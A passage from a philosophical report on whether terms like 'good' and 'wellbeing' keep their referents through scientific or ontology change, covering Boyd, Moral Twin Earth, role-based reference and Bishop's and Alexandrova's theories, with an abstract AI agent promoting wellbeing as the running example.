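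Rivat proposes looking at the range of sizes, speeds, energies or other quantities over which the theory makes accurate predictions. On this proposal, a term refers to something only if scientists can specify that thing within this range, and only the parts of the description that apply within the range help fix the reference.

In the early 1910s, Ernest Rutherford and his colleagues fired charged particles at thin metal foils and concluded from the scattering that atoms contain a tiny, massive centre of charge. On Rivat's account, "atomic nucleus" referred to that compact charge. A description of the nucleus as a single point would have played no part in fixing the reference, because the experiments could not probe such small distances. Rutherford's term therefore still referred to something after physicists discovered that nuclei contain protons and neutrons.

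The method works best for effective theories, which state explicitly where they may break down. Rivat rewrites Newton's law for a falling body of mass *m* as

*m* d²*r*/d*t*² = −(*GMm*/*r*²)(1 + *b*₁*r*₀/*r* + *b*₂(*r*₀/*r*)² + …).

Here *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* is the Earth's mass and *r* is the distance from its centre. *r*₀ is the distance at which the law may fail, and the coefficients *b*₁ and *b*₂ allow for unknown physics. Later physics suggests that *r*₀ is about 9 mm for the Earth. At the surface, *r* is about 6,400 km, so *r*₀/*r* is around one part in a billion.

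Whatever the new physics turns out to be, it hardly affects the law far from *r*₀. Physicists therefore have a reason to expect that "gravity", understood as a relation between distant massive bodies, will keep its referent.

Physicists who applied Rivat's test to the ether at the time would have had reason to be cautious. Diffraction and interference were good evidence that light behaves like a wave over large distances, and it would do so in any of the media they had proposed. But they had no comparable evidence about a molecular medium at much smaller distances.

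Phlogiston theorists had good evidence that burning involves an exchange of some substance. Rivat thinks they could have referred successfully to a "principle of combustion" if they had left open whether it was absorbed or emitted. But the term "phlogiston" involved further assumptions. Theorists commonly supposed that phlogiston was lighter than air, to explain why most metals gain weight when heated in air, though nobody could test this independently.

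It is less clear that the test could have identified "Vulcan" as empty. Le Verrier had reasoned in much the same way about Neptune, which Johann Galle found in September 1846, and Newton's theory describes planets very accurately. An unexplained motion could mean that there was an undiscovered planet or that the theory had reached its limit. Astronomers could not determine from Newtonian theory alone which was true of Mercury.

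An agent in the middle of an ontology change is in a similar position. The wellbeing agent finds no "pleasant feelings" among its new categories, which could mean that "wellbeing" refers to nothing or that the agent has described wellbeing badly. It cannot settle this just by consulting its new science, because a later theory may overturn that too. In 1790, a chemist who had just accepted Lavoisier's theory would have been right to say that "phlogiston" referred to nothing. But the same theory included caloric, so the chemist would probably have thought, wrongly, that "caloric" referred to something real.

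Rivat's approach suggests that the agent should separate the parts of its old description that it has tested from those it has not. It might have good evidence that something about people's lives improves when severe pain stops, whichever theory of the brain is correct. It might have much less evidence that what improves is a single process that comes in measurable amounts. The sciences of wellbeing have nothing like *r*₀ to mark where their claims become unreliable, though Rivat suggests that less mathematical sciences could use a looser notion of range.

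"Wellbeing" is less likely to refer to nothing if its users treated only the well-tested part of their description as essential. But a thinner description is also more likely to fit several things. When severe pain stops, a person's mood, bodily regulation and ability to act may all improve, so the description "what improves when severe pain stops" does not determine which of them is wellbeing.

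## Moral terms and causal history

P4 applies the causal theory to value terms. "Good" and "right" are harder cases than "water" or "Gödel", because nobody can name an occasion on which someone baptised goodness. A causal theorist could still say that "right" refers to whatever property people first used it for, provided each later speaker meant to refer to the same thing as the one before. According to *Against and For Ethical Naturalism* (2022), philosophers who extend the causal theory to moral terms have struggled to explain genuine moral disagreement, and David Brink proposed instead that a moral term refers to the property that regulates how people use it. Critics have mainly targeted an earlier version of this idea, which Boyd set out in *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988).

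### Regulation by a property

Boyd defends moral realism, the view that moral claims are true or false largely independently of anyone's moral opinions, and that ordinary moral reasoning is a fairly reliable way to find out which are true. He thinks moral terms get their referents as scientific terms do. His formula, which he calls rough and restricts to normal cases, is this:

A term *t* refers to a property *k* if and only if causal mechanisms tend, over time, to make what people say using *t* approximately true of *k*.

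The mechanisms typically include reasonably accurate ways of recognising clear instances of *k*, the passing on of roughly true beliefs about it, and deference to experts. When these mechanisms are in place, *k* regulates the use of *t*. Boyd adds that using *t* must give people significant knowledge of *k* and not of other properties.

The words "over time" separate Boyd's account from a descriptivism that goes by best fit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 55% of what people now say with the word "good" is true of property A and 65% is true of property B. People notice and correct their mistakes about A, so a century later the figures are 75% and 60%. A best-fit descriptivist has to say that "good" first referred to B and later to A. On Boyd's account it referred to A all along, as long as the mechanisms behind the corrections were already working at the start.

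This leaves room for serious error. Most people may always have believed that morality consists of God's laws. Boyd thinks they were wrong, but their judgments about what is good still responded to facts about human needs. Similarly, biologists before Darwin attributed the features of animals to divine planning but still learned a great deal about anatomy.

The divine right of kings is a harder case, because the interests of kings seem to have governed sixteenth-century talk of that right. Boyd replies that the doctrine could serve kings only if people also used moral language when ordinary people's needs were at stake. Otherwise, telling subjects that the king had a right to rule would not have impressed them. That is plausible, but it shows only that human needs influenced the word to some extent, not that they influenced it more than anything else did.

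Boyd's account supports P4 only on a broad reading of "history", because the account includes current mechanisms and what they tend to produce later, as well as the events that led to the present use. If a new ontology changes which experts people trust or how they recognise instances, it can change what regulates the term. So even if Boyd is right about "good", the argument depends more on P2, because the old regulation must continue after the change.

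### Goodness as a cluster

Boyd also has to say which property regulates "good". He expects it to be what he calls a homeostatic property cluster, rather than a single hidden essence like H2O. Such a cluster is a group of properties that tend to occur together, either because having some of them favours having the others or because an underlying process maintains them all. Many of the kinds that scientists study are clusters of this sort.

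Health is one of Boyd's examples. Sleeping well, fighting off infections and having energy support one another, and medical research can discover which properties belong in the cluster and what holds them together. If someone has only some of these properties, there may be no fact about whether they are healthy. He does not consider this indeterminacy a defect. New species develop through intermediate populations, so a biologist who drew a sharp line between two species would misrepresent how evolution works.

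On his proposal, moral goodness is a cluster of things that satisfy important human needs. These needs are physical and medical, but probably also include love and friendship, cooperation, control over one's own life, art and recreation. In moderation, these goods support one another, and satisfying one person's needs tends to help satisfy other people's. Mutual respect, democracy and access to education help keep the cluster together. An action or policy is good to the extent that it promotes the goods in the cluster or strengthens the mechanisms that unite them.

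If this is what goodness is, we can explain how it could regulate the use of a word. Evolution has made people fairly good at recognising their own needs and those of others, and they learn more from political experience. Boyd thinks nobody could have understood how democracy helps to unite human goods before the first limited democracies existed.

He later added that a cluster can change over time and remain the same cluster, as a species does when it evolves. This complicates the conclusion of the preservation argument. If "good" refers to something that can change in this way, an agent could keep the same referent for centuries and end up promoting a rather different set of things. Its target would be the same only in the sense that an evolving species is the same.

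Boyd admits that his picture is optimistic. Human goods may lack the unity it requires, and there may be two stable ways of balancing them, each neglecting something important. In that case, he would treat "good" like Newtonian "mass", as a term that partially denotes both.

### Moral Twin Earth

In *Troubles on moral twin earth*, Horgan and Timmons (1992) adapted Putnam's thought experiment about water to argue against this kind of theory. Moral Twin Earth is a planet whose people use "good" and "right" much as we do. They reason about wellbeing in these terms, let their judgments guide their choices, and resent people who act against those judgments.

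But the two planets apply the words differently. In Väyrynen's version, from *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, people on Earth call an option "good" if it maximises overall happiness, whereas people on Twin Earth call it "good" if they could will it as a universal law. If someone on Earth says that it is good to kill one innocent person to save many others, and someone on Twin Earth says that it is not, they seem to disagree. By contrast, when Putnam's twins use "water" for XYZ, they do not contradict anyone who says that water is H2O.

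The argument has four premises, which cannot all be true.

- T1. A moral term refers to the natural property that causally regulates its use.
- T2. Different natural properties regulate "good" on the two planets.
- T3. If "good" refers to different properties on the two planets, their people are not disagreeing when one calls an act "good" and the other calls it "not good".
- T4. They are disagreeing.

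T1 and T2 imply that the two words have different referents. T3 then implies that the speakers are talking past each other, which contradicts T4. An example from *Moral Kombat* illustrates the reasoning behind T3. Sonya says that policies promoting gender inequality are wrong, and Kano, who comes from another world, says that they are not wrong. If they use "wrong" for different properties, he has not denied what she asserted, so both could be right. Horgan and Timmons keep T2, T3 and T4 and reject T1.

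Horgan and Timmons also state the argument in terms of which questions competent speakers treat as settled. G. E. Moore had argued in 1903 that "good" has no definition, because for any proposed definition, such as "pleasant", one can still sensibly ask whether pleasant things are good. The causal theory seemed to undermine his argument, since people could once sensibly ask whether water is H2O, and it is. Horgan and Timmons reply that once we learn that H2O regulates our use of "water", the question is closed, but if we learned that pleasure regulates our use of "good", we could still sensibly ask whether pleasure is good.

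Sayre-McCord (1997), in *'Good' On Twin Earth*, thinks this misdescribes the causal theory. The claim that "water" refers to whatever regulates its use is a philosophical hypothesis about the word, and someone can speak perfect English without knowing whether it is true. So linguistic competence alone does not close even the question about water.

If the Twin Earth argument succeeds, regulation by a natural property is not enough to fix what a moral term refers to, and Boyd's version of P4 is false. Moral terms could still refer, and history could still help determine what they refer to. The argument also does not establish Horgan and Timmons's own theory, which holds that moral judgments are genuine beliefs but do not describe anything. *Como um cognitivista moral pode aceitar o experimento de pensamento da Terra* (Franco 2023) explains how someone can accept the thought experiment and reject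 that theory.

### Which premise to give up

Sayre-McCord amends T1. He agrees that something causally regulates our use of "good", but denies that science decides what kind of thing it is. We defer to chemistry on whether two samples are both water, but we look to the best moral theory on whether two institutions are both just, and that theory may group together things that a scientist would never put in one category. On his view, moral terms therefore refer to normatively significant kinds. Followers of John Rawls, utilitarians and egalitarians use different tests for justice, but they can all be responding to instances of the same moral kind, in which case their disagreement is about that kind.

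This explains the disagreement on Twin Earth if a single moral kind lies behind both uses. If none does, Sayre-McCord gives up T4. He describes a community whose word "justice" guides action as ours does, but whose members apply it strictly to whatever conforms to their social rules. Those rules are not even approximately just, and he thinks the members are not talking about justice. We would still oppose them, but the conflict would be over what to care about. Similarly, a convinced hedonist should say that people whose "good" responds to something other than pleasure are not talking about goodness.

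Väyrynen argues that Horgan and Timmons leave out Boyd's requirement that what people say should tend to become true. He asks what would happen if both communities went on reasoning without bias or luck. If their uses of "good" eventually converged, that would be good evidence that one property had regulated both words all along, so T2 would be false. If they never converged, at least one community would be failing to approach the truth about goodness, perhaps because the word has a different role there, the community's original beliefs were too inaccurate to build on, or its methods are unreliable for this subject. In each case, Väyrynen says, it is no longer clear that the two words have the same referent, and the argument works only if that is clear.

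The reply is strong if the communities converge, since Horgan and Timmons cannot simply stipulate both that regulation differs and that Boyd's condition holds in the ordinary way. It is weaker if the communities never converge. Someone who thinks "good" gets its referent from its role in guiding action will find it clear that people with hopeless methods are still wrong about goodness.

A different objection to T3 is that people can conflict without either denying what the other asserted. Two people planning dinner do so if one says "Let's have fish" and the other says "Let's have meat". Väyrynen cites work by David Plunkett and Tim Sundell as disputing that genuine disagreement requires a shared referent. He also lists David Copp among those who try to avoid the problem with a theory of what moral terms mean or of what people convey by using them. A theory of what people convey could place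 the conflict in what the speakers recommend, and T3 would then be false. Horgan and Timmons (2000) reply in *Copping out on moral twin earth* that Copp's attempt only makes the naturalist's difficulties clearer.

David Merli disputes both T3 and T4. He argues that the example leaves out too much, and that filling in the details makes it less obvious that the two communities share a subject. He also suggests treating the final "ought" before an action as an expression of what to do, and all other moral judgments as descriptions of natural facts. People on the two planets could then conflict over what to do even if their moral descriptions were about different properties.

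Janice Dowell replies that our intuitions about the case carry little weight, so T4 lacks support. One reason to think so is that speaking English well doesn't give anyone special knowledge of what words refer to in a language spoken on another planet. Other critics accept the odd result that the speakers don't disagree, a response that *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* (2014) discusses. Jorn Sonderholm tried to show that the intuitions are unreliable, and Horgan and Timmons defended them in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*.

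Dowell's point applies to both sides. The experiments on "Gödel" and "water" already gave reason to be careful with judgments about imaginary cases, and Moral Twin Earth is further from ordinary life than either. But anyone who dismisses T4 for this reason can't then use similar cases to support P4. At most, the replies establish that Boyd's theory has not been refuted. They provide little evidence that causal history fixes what "good" refers to.

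### Reference fixed by role

If T4 is true, the obvious thing the two communities share is what they do with the word. Several philosophers therefore hold that a moral term's role in deliberation or feeling determines its referent.

Ralph Wedgwood starts from the role of moral judgments in practical reasoning. He suggests, as a first approximation, that judging an act to be morally wrong leads a person to judge that not doing it would be better, all things considered. A theorist who starts from this role can say that "wrong" refers to whatever property makes the step from the first judgment to the second correct. New beliefs about which acts are wrong don't change the role, so they don't change the referent. But if people still labelled acts "wrong" and no longer drew that conclusion, the word would lose what had fixed its referent, however long its history.

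In *Normative Reference Magnets*, Williams defends a more explicit claim, the stability thesis. In its simplest form, the thesis is that, necessarily, any concept that plays the role of moral wrongness refers to moral wrongness. He uses blame as a working example of the role. Someone who judges an act wrong blames the person who did it, unless there was an excuse, and someone who judges it not wrong doesn't. His working example of the property is violating Kant's categorical imperative, though he says the argument works with other choices.

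He derives stability from a theory of how thoughts get their content. On this theory, the right interpretation of a person is the one on which they respond as well as possible to good reasons, given their experience and behaviour. Suppose Sally has a concept W, and judging that Harry's cheating was W makes her blame him. The derivation has three steps.

1. The right interpretation of Sally makes her as reasonable as possible overall.
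2. That interpretation also makes the link between W and blame as reasonable as possible. Williams calls this assumption conceptual role determinism.
3. The link is reasonable only if W stands for wrongness. It is not reasonable to blame people directly for a feature that doesn't entail wrongness, or to excuse them just because their act lacked some narrower feature, such as deceit for selfish ends.

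So W refers to wrongness, even if Sally is a utilitarian who believes that wrongness is failing to maximise pleasure, which we are assuming is false. Her belief can be a reasonable conclusion from her evidence, but blaming people directly for failing to maximise pleasure would not be reasonable.

Williams accepts one kind of exception. Suzy also blames people for acts she judges to be W, but she treats it as a basic rule, not a conclusion, that any act that fails to maximise pleasure is W. Because no interpretation makes both habits reasonable, Williams concludes that her concept does not determinately refer to wrongness, and he limits the thesis to cases where the second step holds. The distinction could matter after an ontology change. An agent that infers from evidence that wellbeing is activity in a certain circuit resembles Sally, but one that adopts this as a basic rule for applying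 the word "wellbeing" resembles Suzy.

The thesis also doesn't cover a concept that has lost its role, because it makes playing the role sufficient but not necessary for referring to wrongness. It also depends on the assumption that moral reasons apply to everyone, whatever they want. According to Williams, if Boyd is right that these reasons depend on people's aims, a similar argument works only for agents who have the relevant aim.

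Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson appeal to reference magnetism. They propose that the basic properties of any serious science are maximally natural, and that ethics is such a science. Even if a community's beliefs fit "maximises pleasure" better than they fit permissibility, the naturalness of permissibility outweighs the difference in fit, so their word refers to permissibility.

Williams objects that other sciences have basic properties too. Suppose some egoists think that an act is right when it maximises the agent's own interests, and that maximising self-interest is a property that may be basic in economics or psychology. Suppose also that this property and real rightness both score 1.0 for naturalness, while the egoists' beliefs fit self-interest at 0.8 and rightness at 0.5. Since the two properties are equally natural, fit decides, and the egoists' word refers to self-interest.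 Yet their word guides action just as ours does, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants a term's role to guarantee its referent. Williams avoids this problem by making a property's attraction depend on the role of the concept, so that wrongness is a magnet for concepts linked to blame and not for concepts in general.

Matti Eklund raises a doubt about the whole approach. If two words could have the same role in deliberation and still refer to different properties, people who use one could wonder whether they ought to use the other. But "ought" might itself be one of the two words, and it is hard to see what neutral word they could use to ask the question. Assuming that a word's role in deliberation determines its reference would rule out such pairs of words without explaining why they are impossible. Williams offers an explanation, but it depends on disputed claims about when blame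 is reasonable.

The theories give different answers when an agent's descriptions change and when the role of its term changes.

| Theory | Descriptions change, role stays | Role changes, history stays |
|---|---|---|
| Boyd | The referent survives if the same property still regulates the term | It survives if regulation continues |
| Sayre-McCord | It survives if the same moral kind still regulates the term | It survives only if people still use the term for a normatively significant kind |
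| Wedgwood | It survives | No guarantee |
| Williams | It survives, except in cases like Suzy's | No guarantee |
| Dunaway and McPherson | It survives unless an equally natural property now fits better | It survives if the moral property still wins on fit and naturalness together |
| Eklund's doubt | Survival needs an explanation that role alone may not supply | History may not help either, if the rival words have different histories |

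### Whether "good" refers at all

J. L. Mackie held that ordinary moral judgments claim to describe objective values, which would give everyone reasons to act regardless of what they want. He thought such values would be too strange to exist, and that our moral judgments are therefore false. As a claim about reference, his error theory implies that "good", like "phlogiston", refers to nothing.

Horgan and Timmons's 1992 paper revives part of Mackie's case. Moral realists say that an act's moral properties depend on its natural ones, so two acts cannot differ morally without some natural difference. Horgan and Timmons reply that this dependence needs an explanation. They think philosophers can explain how mental facts depend on physical facts but not how objective moral facts could depend on natural ones.

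On Boyd's account, the error theory is hard to defend. People may believe that goodness gives everyone a reason to act, but this could be a false belief about a real cluster of human goods, as could the belief that God defines goodness. Boyd says there could be nonhuman thinkers who understood all the facts about goodness and had no interest in them. To show that the false belief makes "good" fail to refer, an error theorist needs something like the hybrid theory of "phlogiston". If the description that the referent must satisfy includes giving everyone a reason to act, and nothing gives everyone such a reason, then "good" refers to nothing.

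So Mackie's conclusion requires a view of reference on which P4 is already false, because history alone would not fix the referent. Sayre-McCord leaves open a different failure, in which the best moral theory recognises no significant kind behind a moral term, as Jeremy Bentham thought when he called talk of rights "nonsense upon stilts". History would then lead to instances that people call "rights" but not to any one moral kind, so P3 would fail too.

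Either way, an agent whose goal is to promote the good might discover that its term "good" never had a referent. It might then be sensible for the agent to adopt Boyd's cluster of human goods as a replacement, but it would be choosing a new target rather than keeping one it already had.

### One community before and after

The Twin Earth argument can also be applied to a single community at two times. Suppose property A regulates the word "good" in some country. Its people then adopt a new science of the mind, after which property B regulates the word. They still use "good" to praise, blame and decide what to do. A politician now says that a policy their grandparents called "good" was not good.

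She seems to be disagreeing with the grandparents. Yet on a simple reading of T1, her word refers to B and theirs referred to A, so she isn't contradicting them. Anyone who finds this unacceptable has the same reason to reject T1 that Horgan and Timmons had.

Applied this way, the argument counts against P4 but supports the preservation argument's conclusion. If the politician disagrees with her grandparents in the sense that T3 requires, the word has kept its referent through the ontology change. The word's role could have preserved the referent, in which case the goal may be safe even though history does not fix reference.

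The comparison holds for the word's role. In both cases, people use a word to guide action and apply it by different standards, and it is natural to say that they disagree. We talk about real predecessors the same way. Few people would say that defenders of slavery were using "right" for some other property and may have been correct about which things had it.

The comparison with Moral Twin Earth breaks down because the politician shares a linguistic history with her grandparents. The inhabitants of the two planets learned their words separately, and only for that reason could the case distinguish a theory based on role from one based on transmission. The politician learned her word from people who learned it from her grandparents. If she means to use it as they did, a theory based on transmission allows that her word still refers to A and that she is either mistaken about A or has discovered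 something new about it. Both theories then predict disagreement, so the judgment that she disagrees does not favor either.

Väyrynen's distinction also works differently here, because before and after are two stages of one inquiry. The new science might bring people closer to the truth about whatever regulated "good" from the start. In that case, people had misdescribed the property, and B did not replace A. But the change might instead be a distortion, for instance because the new instruments measure only what is easy to measure. On Boyd's account, whether the change is progress or distortion depends on how the use of the word tends to develop, and people living through the change may not be able to tell.

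Cases where a term's role and its causal history favor different referents are more informative. Suppose that after the change people call a policy "good" only if it satisfies a fixed list of rules, and that human needs no longer affect how they apply the word or revise the list. They still blame anyone who opposes a "good" policy. On Williams's view, if they arrived at the rules by reasoning, they are still thinking about goodness but getting it badly wrong. On Boyd's view, the word will eventually refer to something else, because nothing now tends to make what they say true of human goods.

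In the reverse case, scholars go on using "good" for the satisfaction of human needs and keep learning more about it, but people no longer base choices, praise or blame on their findings. The word still refers to goodness on Boyd's account, but on Wedgwood's it has lost the role that fixed its referent.

The people in these examples cannot settle the matter by asking themselves whether they are still talking about the same thing. Those who follow the list of rules would probably say yes, because they inherited the word and still feel strongly about what it applies to. They would say so whether or not human needs still affected how they used the word.

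## The term "wellbeing"

Psychologists measure wellbeing and look for its causes, much as chemists study water. But "wellbeing" is also evaluative, like "right", so anyone who says that a policy improves people's wellbeing has said something in its favour. Alexandrova (2018) calls scientific claims of this kind "mixed claims". An example is the claim that long commutes go with lower wellbeing. P4 could therefore hold for the descriptive side of the word and fail for the evaluative side.

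### What could ground the word

Nobody baptised wellbeing, but people constantly apply the word, and phrases such as "doing well", to particular people. Sometimes they are talking about a felt episode, as when a patient says she feels well again on her first day without pain, and sometimes about a whole life. *The Network Theory of Well-Being* (Bishop 2012) describes a woman called Felicity, who has a happy relationship, close friends, a sport she enjoys and a successful career. Most people who knew her would say she was doing well.

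Surveys may add another kind of grounding. Researchers ask people whether they agree with statements such as "I am satisfied with my life as a whole", then report the answers as levels of wellbeing. One such study named Boulder, Colorado, the happiest place in the United States, and Heathwood asks how studies like this can claim to measure happiness.

A survey score is an effect of whatever the researchers want to study, so "wellbeing" doesn't refer to scores, just as "heat" doesn't refer to the height of the mercury in a thermometer. But people who relied only on scores might come to use the word for whatever produces them. Mitchell and Alexandrova (2020), in *Well-Being and Pluralism*, point out that researchers have no gold standard for testing a wellbeing questionnaire. Researchers judge a questionnaire partly by whether it agrees with other measures, so an error that all the measures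 share could go unnoticed.

Felicity is a good sample of wellbeing, but philosophers disagree about what she is a sample of.

- According to hedonism, her wellbeing is the balance of enjoyment over suffering in her life.
- According to informed desire theory, it is the satisfaction of her informed desires. In Peter Railton's version, these are the desires that a fully informed and rational Felicity would want the actual Felicity to have.
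- According to objective list theories, certain goods improve her life whether or not she wants or enjoys them. Guy Fletcher's list consists of achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue.

This is the qua problem again. Felicity enjoys her friendships, wants them, and has them, so pointing at her, or at more people like her, does not show whether "wellbeing" refers to the enjoyment, the satisfied desire or the friendships themselves.

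Philosophers usually separate these candidates with imaginary cases. In a well-known one by Robert Nozick, a machine stimulates a person's brain to produce any experiences he likes. Suppose Richard spends his life in the machine, while Anthony has the same experiences in the real world. Hedonism implies that they are equally well off, but most philosophers think Anthony is better off. A difficult case for desire theory is a man who wants the number of atoms in the universe to be prime. If the number is prime, his desire is satisfied, but it is hard to see how that improves his life.

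Nobody has lived in Nozick's machine, so nobody has grounded "wellbeing" in someone like Richard or refused to apply it to him. The word's history does include real foils, but these mostly rule out crude versions of the theories. For example, people deny that the next dose of heroin is good for an addict who craves it. This counts against the view that satisfying any desire improves a life, but not against informed desire theory, because a fully informed addict would presumably not want himself to want the drug.

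### Bishop's network theory

Michael Bishop, who joined Stich in criticising arguments from reference, thinks each of these theories describes part of a larger thing. He set out his view in the 2012 paper and developed it in a book, *The Good Life*. He starts by observing that the good things in Felicity's life cause one another. Her optimism helps her succeed at work, her success makes her more confident and strengthens some of her relationships, and her friends' support helps her at work. Bishop calls such a self-sustaining set of feelings, attitudes, traits and dealings with the world a positive causal network.

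A network counts as positive if it contains relatively many states of these sorts:

1. states that feel good;
2. states that tend, within the network, to produce states that feel good;
3. states that the person values;
4. states that the person's culture values.

Bishop thinks a person's wellbeing depends on the strength of their positive causal networks and of any fragments of such networks. A network is stronger the longer it can last and the wider the range of circumstances it can survive. He needs fragments to explain why a miserable man with no network is still better off laughing at a Harold Lloyd film than brooding. Enjoying the film is a fragment because it is the type of state that could be a significant link in a network for someone like him.

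Bishop finds these networks in existing psychological research. In experiments, people in a good mood were more likely to start conversations with strangers and shared more about themselves. In a study by Paul Costa and Robert McCrae, extraverted people tended to have more positive feelings and to be more satisfied with life ten years later. Friendships in turn contribute to good moods, so the links form a cycle. Bishop admits that one could object to the evidence for any single link, for instance because a correlation need not be causal, but he thinks something like this network exists.

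The theory suits a causal account of reference because a positive causal network is the kind of property cluster Boyd had in mind for goodness. People could have referred to such networks for centuries without knowing about them, as speakers in 1750 referred to H2O. The network also explains why the other features of Felicity's life occur together, as a kind's super-explanatory property is supposed to do.

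The best argument for the theory is that it makes sense of the psychology and explains why its rivals seemed right. People in strong networks usually enjoy their lives and get much of what they want, so hedonism and informed desire theory are approximately true. Objective list theories include many of the right parts but leave out how they fit together, which Bishop (2016) compares to describing an elephant as an assortment of elephant parts.

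But causal structure alone doesn't distinguish wellbeing from other self-sustaining conditions. *Feelin' Groovy*, a blog post on the network theory, gives the example of Scrooge, who sullenly and mechanically keeps getting richer. His success leads to more success, but he does not have wellbeing. Depression can sustain itself too. Bishop excludes these cases with his conditions for a positive network, so he needs a description as well as a causal structure.

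Two of those conditions also depend on what people value. If a culture stopped valuing professional success, some networks might no longer count as positive, even if nothing else about them changed. "Wellbeing" could still refer to the same property, but different lives would have it. An agent promoting wellbeing in this sense could sometimes succeed by changing only what people value.

Bishop's method is not purely causal either. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews discussion of *The Good Life*, he looks for whatever makes sense of the science and also makes most common-sense judgments about wellbeing true. A descriptivist would impose the second requirement, and the combination resembles Lewis's trade-off between naturalness and fit. The network is therefore a good candidate for a causal theorist, but Bishop's reasons for choosing it do not show that causal history alone fixes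 what "wellbeing" refers to.

The reviewer also raises a difficulty about the evaluative side of the word. Even if the network theory explains psychologists' findings better than Aristotle's theory of flourishing does, it is unclear why that should lead parents to want positive causal networks for their children instead of Aristotelian flourishing. The reviewer suggests that Bishop might reply that people already care about these networks, since otherwise "wellbeing" would not refer to them. This reply makes people's concern part of what fixes the reference, which brings the theory closer to a role-based one.

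### Alexandrova's contextualism

In *Fitting Science To Values And Values To Science*, the introduction to her book *A Philosophy for the Science of Well-Being*, Alexandrova (2017) rejects the search for a single referent of "wellbeing". Her view, which she calls variantism, is that there is no all-purpose concept of wellbeing and no all-purpose theory of it. Her main reason for denying that there is a single concept is that what people mean by "wellbeing" depends on the context.

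In her example, three people ask a pregnant woman called Masha about her wellbeing. A stranger who sees her slip on the ice wants to know whether she is hurt. At dinner, a close friend hears that she is worried about her partner's insecure job and unhappy about leaving her PhD, and concludes that she is not doing well. A social worker asks about her savings and family support, and concludes that she is doing fine.

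Gavran Miloš (2026) explains in *Capabilitarian Well-Being and the Limits of Contextualism* that Alexandrova concludes from such cases that the threshold for doing well depends on the context and, more radically, that what wellbeing consists in does too. The word "ready" is similar, since being ready for bed and being ready for an exam are different conditions.

The strongest argument for the radical conclusion comes from professional practice. Mitchell and Alexandrova compare a nurse caring for dying patients with an urban planner. The planner may measure wellbeing by access to parks, public services and sports facilities, while the nurse may use a measure that hardly overlaps with the planner's. If both were measuring parts of a single overall condition, adding the planner's measure should help the nurse understand a patient's wellbeing better. Mitchell and Alexandrova think the nurse would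 learn nothing useful from it, and that the combined measure might not even make sense.

Alexandrova also argues that general theories of wellbeing fit some people badly. Most describe an ideal rational adult. Hedonism also covers children, but in her view it leaves out the importance of growth and exploration. With the public health scientist Ramesh Raghavan, she developed a separate account of child wellbeing, which treats childhood both as preparation for adult life and as valuable in itself. She calls this kind of account a mid-level theory because it is more specific than hedonism and more general than a questionnaire.

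In a review of *A Philosophy for the Science of Well-Being*, Besser wonders whether hedonism can be wrong about children without this counting against it as a general theory. Gavran Miloš, following Jennifer Hawkins and Guy Fletcher, objects that a word can be sensitive to context and still stand for one concept. Masha's friend asks about her feelings because he assumes she is physically well. If he learned she had broken her leg, he would presumably take that into account too. Fletcher accepts that the threshold for doing well varies, since we might say that someone is doing well a few days after a serious car accident. But he denies that what wellbeing consists in varies too.

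The nurse's case doesn't fully answer this objection. A patient who loves parks may be worse off for being unable to visit one, even if the nurse can't change that and has no reason to measure it. The example shows that different professionals need different information about wellbeing, but they could all still be interested in the same thing.

*Well-being monism defended* (2022), a reply to Mitchell and Alexandrova, takes monism to require at least some essence that unites all legitimate uses of "wellbeing". Mitchell and Alexandrova allow that these uses may share a core, roughly how someone is doing, but think it is too thin to pick out only wellbeing. A causal theorist needs more than this core, because P3 requires the word's history to lead to one property.

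If Alexandrova is right, P3 holds at most within a context. Social workers may ground "wellbeing" in one property and psychologists in another, and each group's use can still be determinate. Masha's friend and the social worker seemed to disagree, but the disagreement disappears once each explains what they were asking about. This makes "wellbeing" less like "right", since people who disagree about whether slavery is right cannot settle the matter that way.

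An instruction to "promote human wellbeing" therefore needs a context. Its designers may have meant overall wellbeing, which Alexandrova accepts as one legitimate sense among others, but the agent could not learn this from the word's history alone. Bishop needs to add conditions to the causal structure, and Alexandrova needs to add the speaker's purpose. On both views, P4 is false of "wellbeing" if "fixes" means that history alone determines what the word refers to.

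### What wellbeing research measures

Measurement might seem able to settle whether wellbeing is one kind of thing. Many economists who study happiness estimate an equation of this form:

*W*ᵢₜ = *α* + *βx*ᵢₜ + *ε*ᵢₜ.

Here *W*ᵢₜ is the reported wellbeing of person *i* at time *t*, *x*ᵢₜ is circumstances such as income, and *ε*ᵢₜ is measurement error and everything unobserved. *α* is a constant, and *β* is the change in reported wellbeing that goes with a change in circumstances. *W*ᵢₜ has to be a single number, and researchers usually use life satisfaction. The equation may predict that number well, but accurate prediction doesn't establish that the number measures wellbeing rather than one part of it.

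Findings about wellbeing depend on how it is measured. Alexandrova, in *Is there a single concept of well-being?*, recalls a debate between psychologists who recorded people's feelings from moment to moment and others who asked people to judge their lives as a whole. The two methods gave different results even for how painful colonoscopies were overall. She concluded that the two sides were studying different phenomena. Life evaluations also rise with income more reliably than measures of emotional wellbeing do.

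Some doubts about life satisfaction scores have weakened because later studies did not replicate earlier reports that finding a coin or seeing someone in a wheelchair could drastically change people's answers. The scores may be fairly stable and still measure something different from how people feel.

Bishop can accept all this, because the parts of a cluster need not always go together, any more than the parts of health do in Boyd's example. The network theory would be in doubt only if good feelings, satisfaction and success had little tendency to support one another. The reviewer of *The Good Life* thinks that Bishop's evidence largely rules this out, but adds that many ordinary lives may lack the unity of very good or very bad ones. "Wellbeing" might then refer to a network in Felicity's case and to a loose collection of fragments in most other people's.

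### Four ontology changes

This section applies three theories of reference to find what happens to the referent of "wellbeing" in each of the four changes below. On the version of the causal theory used here, the word refers to the property that explains the samples of wellbeing. On the descriptivist theory, it refers to whatever fits people's beliefs about wellbeing well enough. On the role-based theory, it refers to whatever people have reason to want for someone for that person's own sake. Defenders of these theories have mostly not discussed the four cases, so the verdicts are this report's own applications of the theories.

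**Feelings turn out to be neural states.** If pleasant feelings are a single kind of brain state, this discovery is like learning that water is H2O, and the word keeps its referent. In the wellbeing agent's new science, however, they are not a single kind. If "wellbeing" referred to a neural kind behind pleasant feelings, it could now be like "jade", which turned out to cover two different minerals. Bishop's network theory avoids this problem because different brain processes could sustain the same pattern of causes. On the role-based theory, learning how the brain produces relief gives nobody a reason to stop wanting relief for people in pain.

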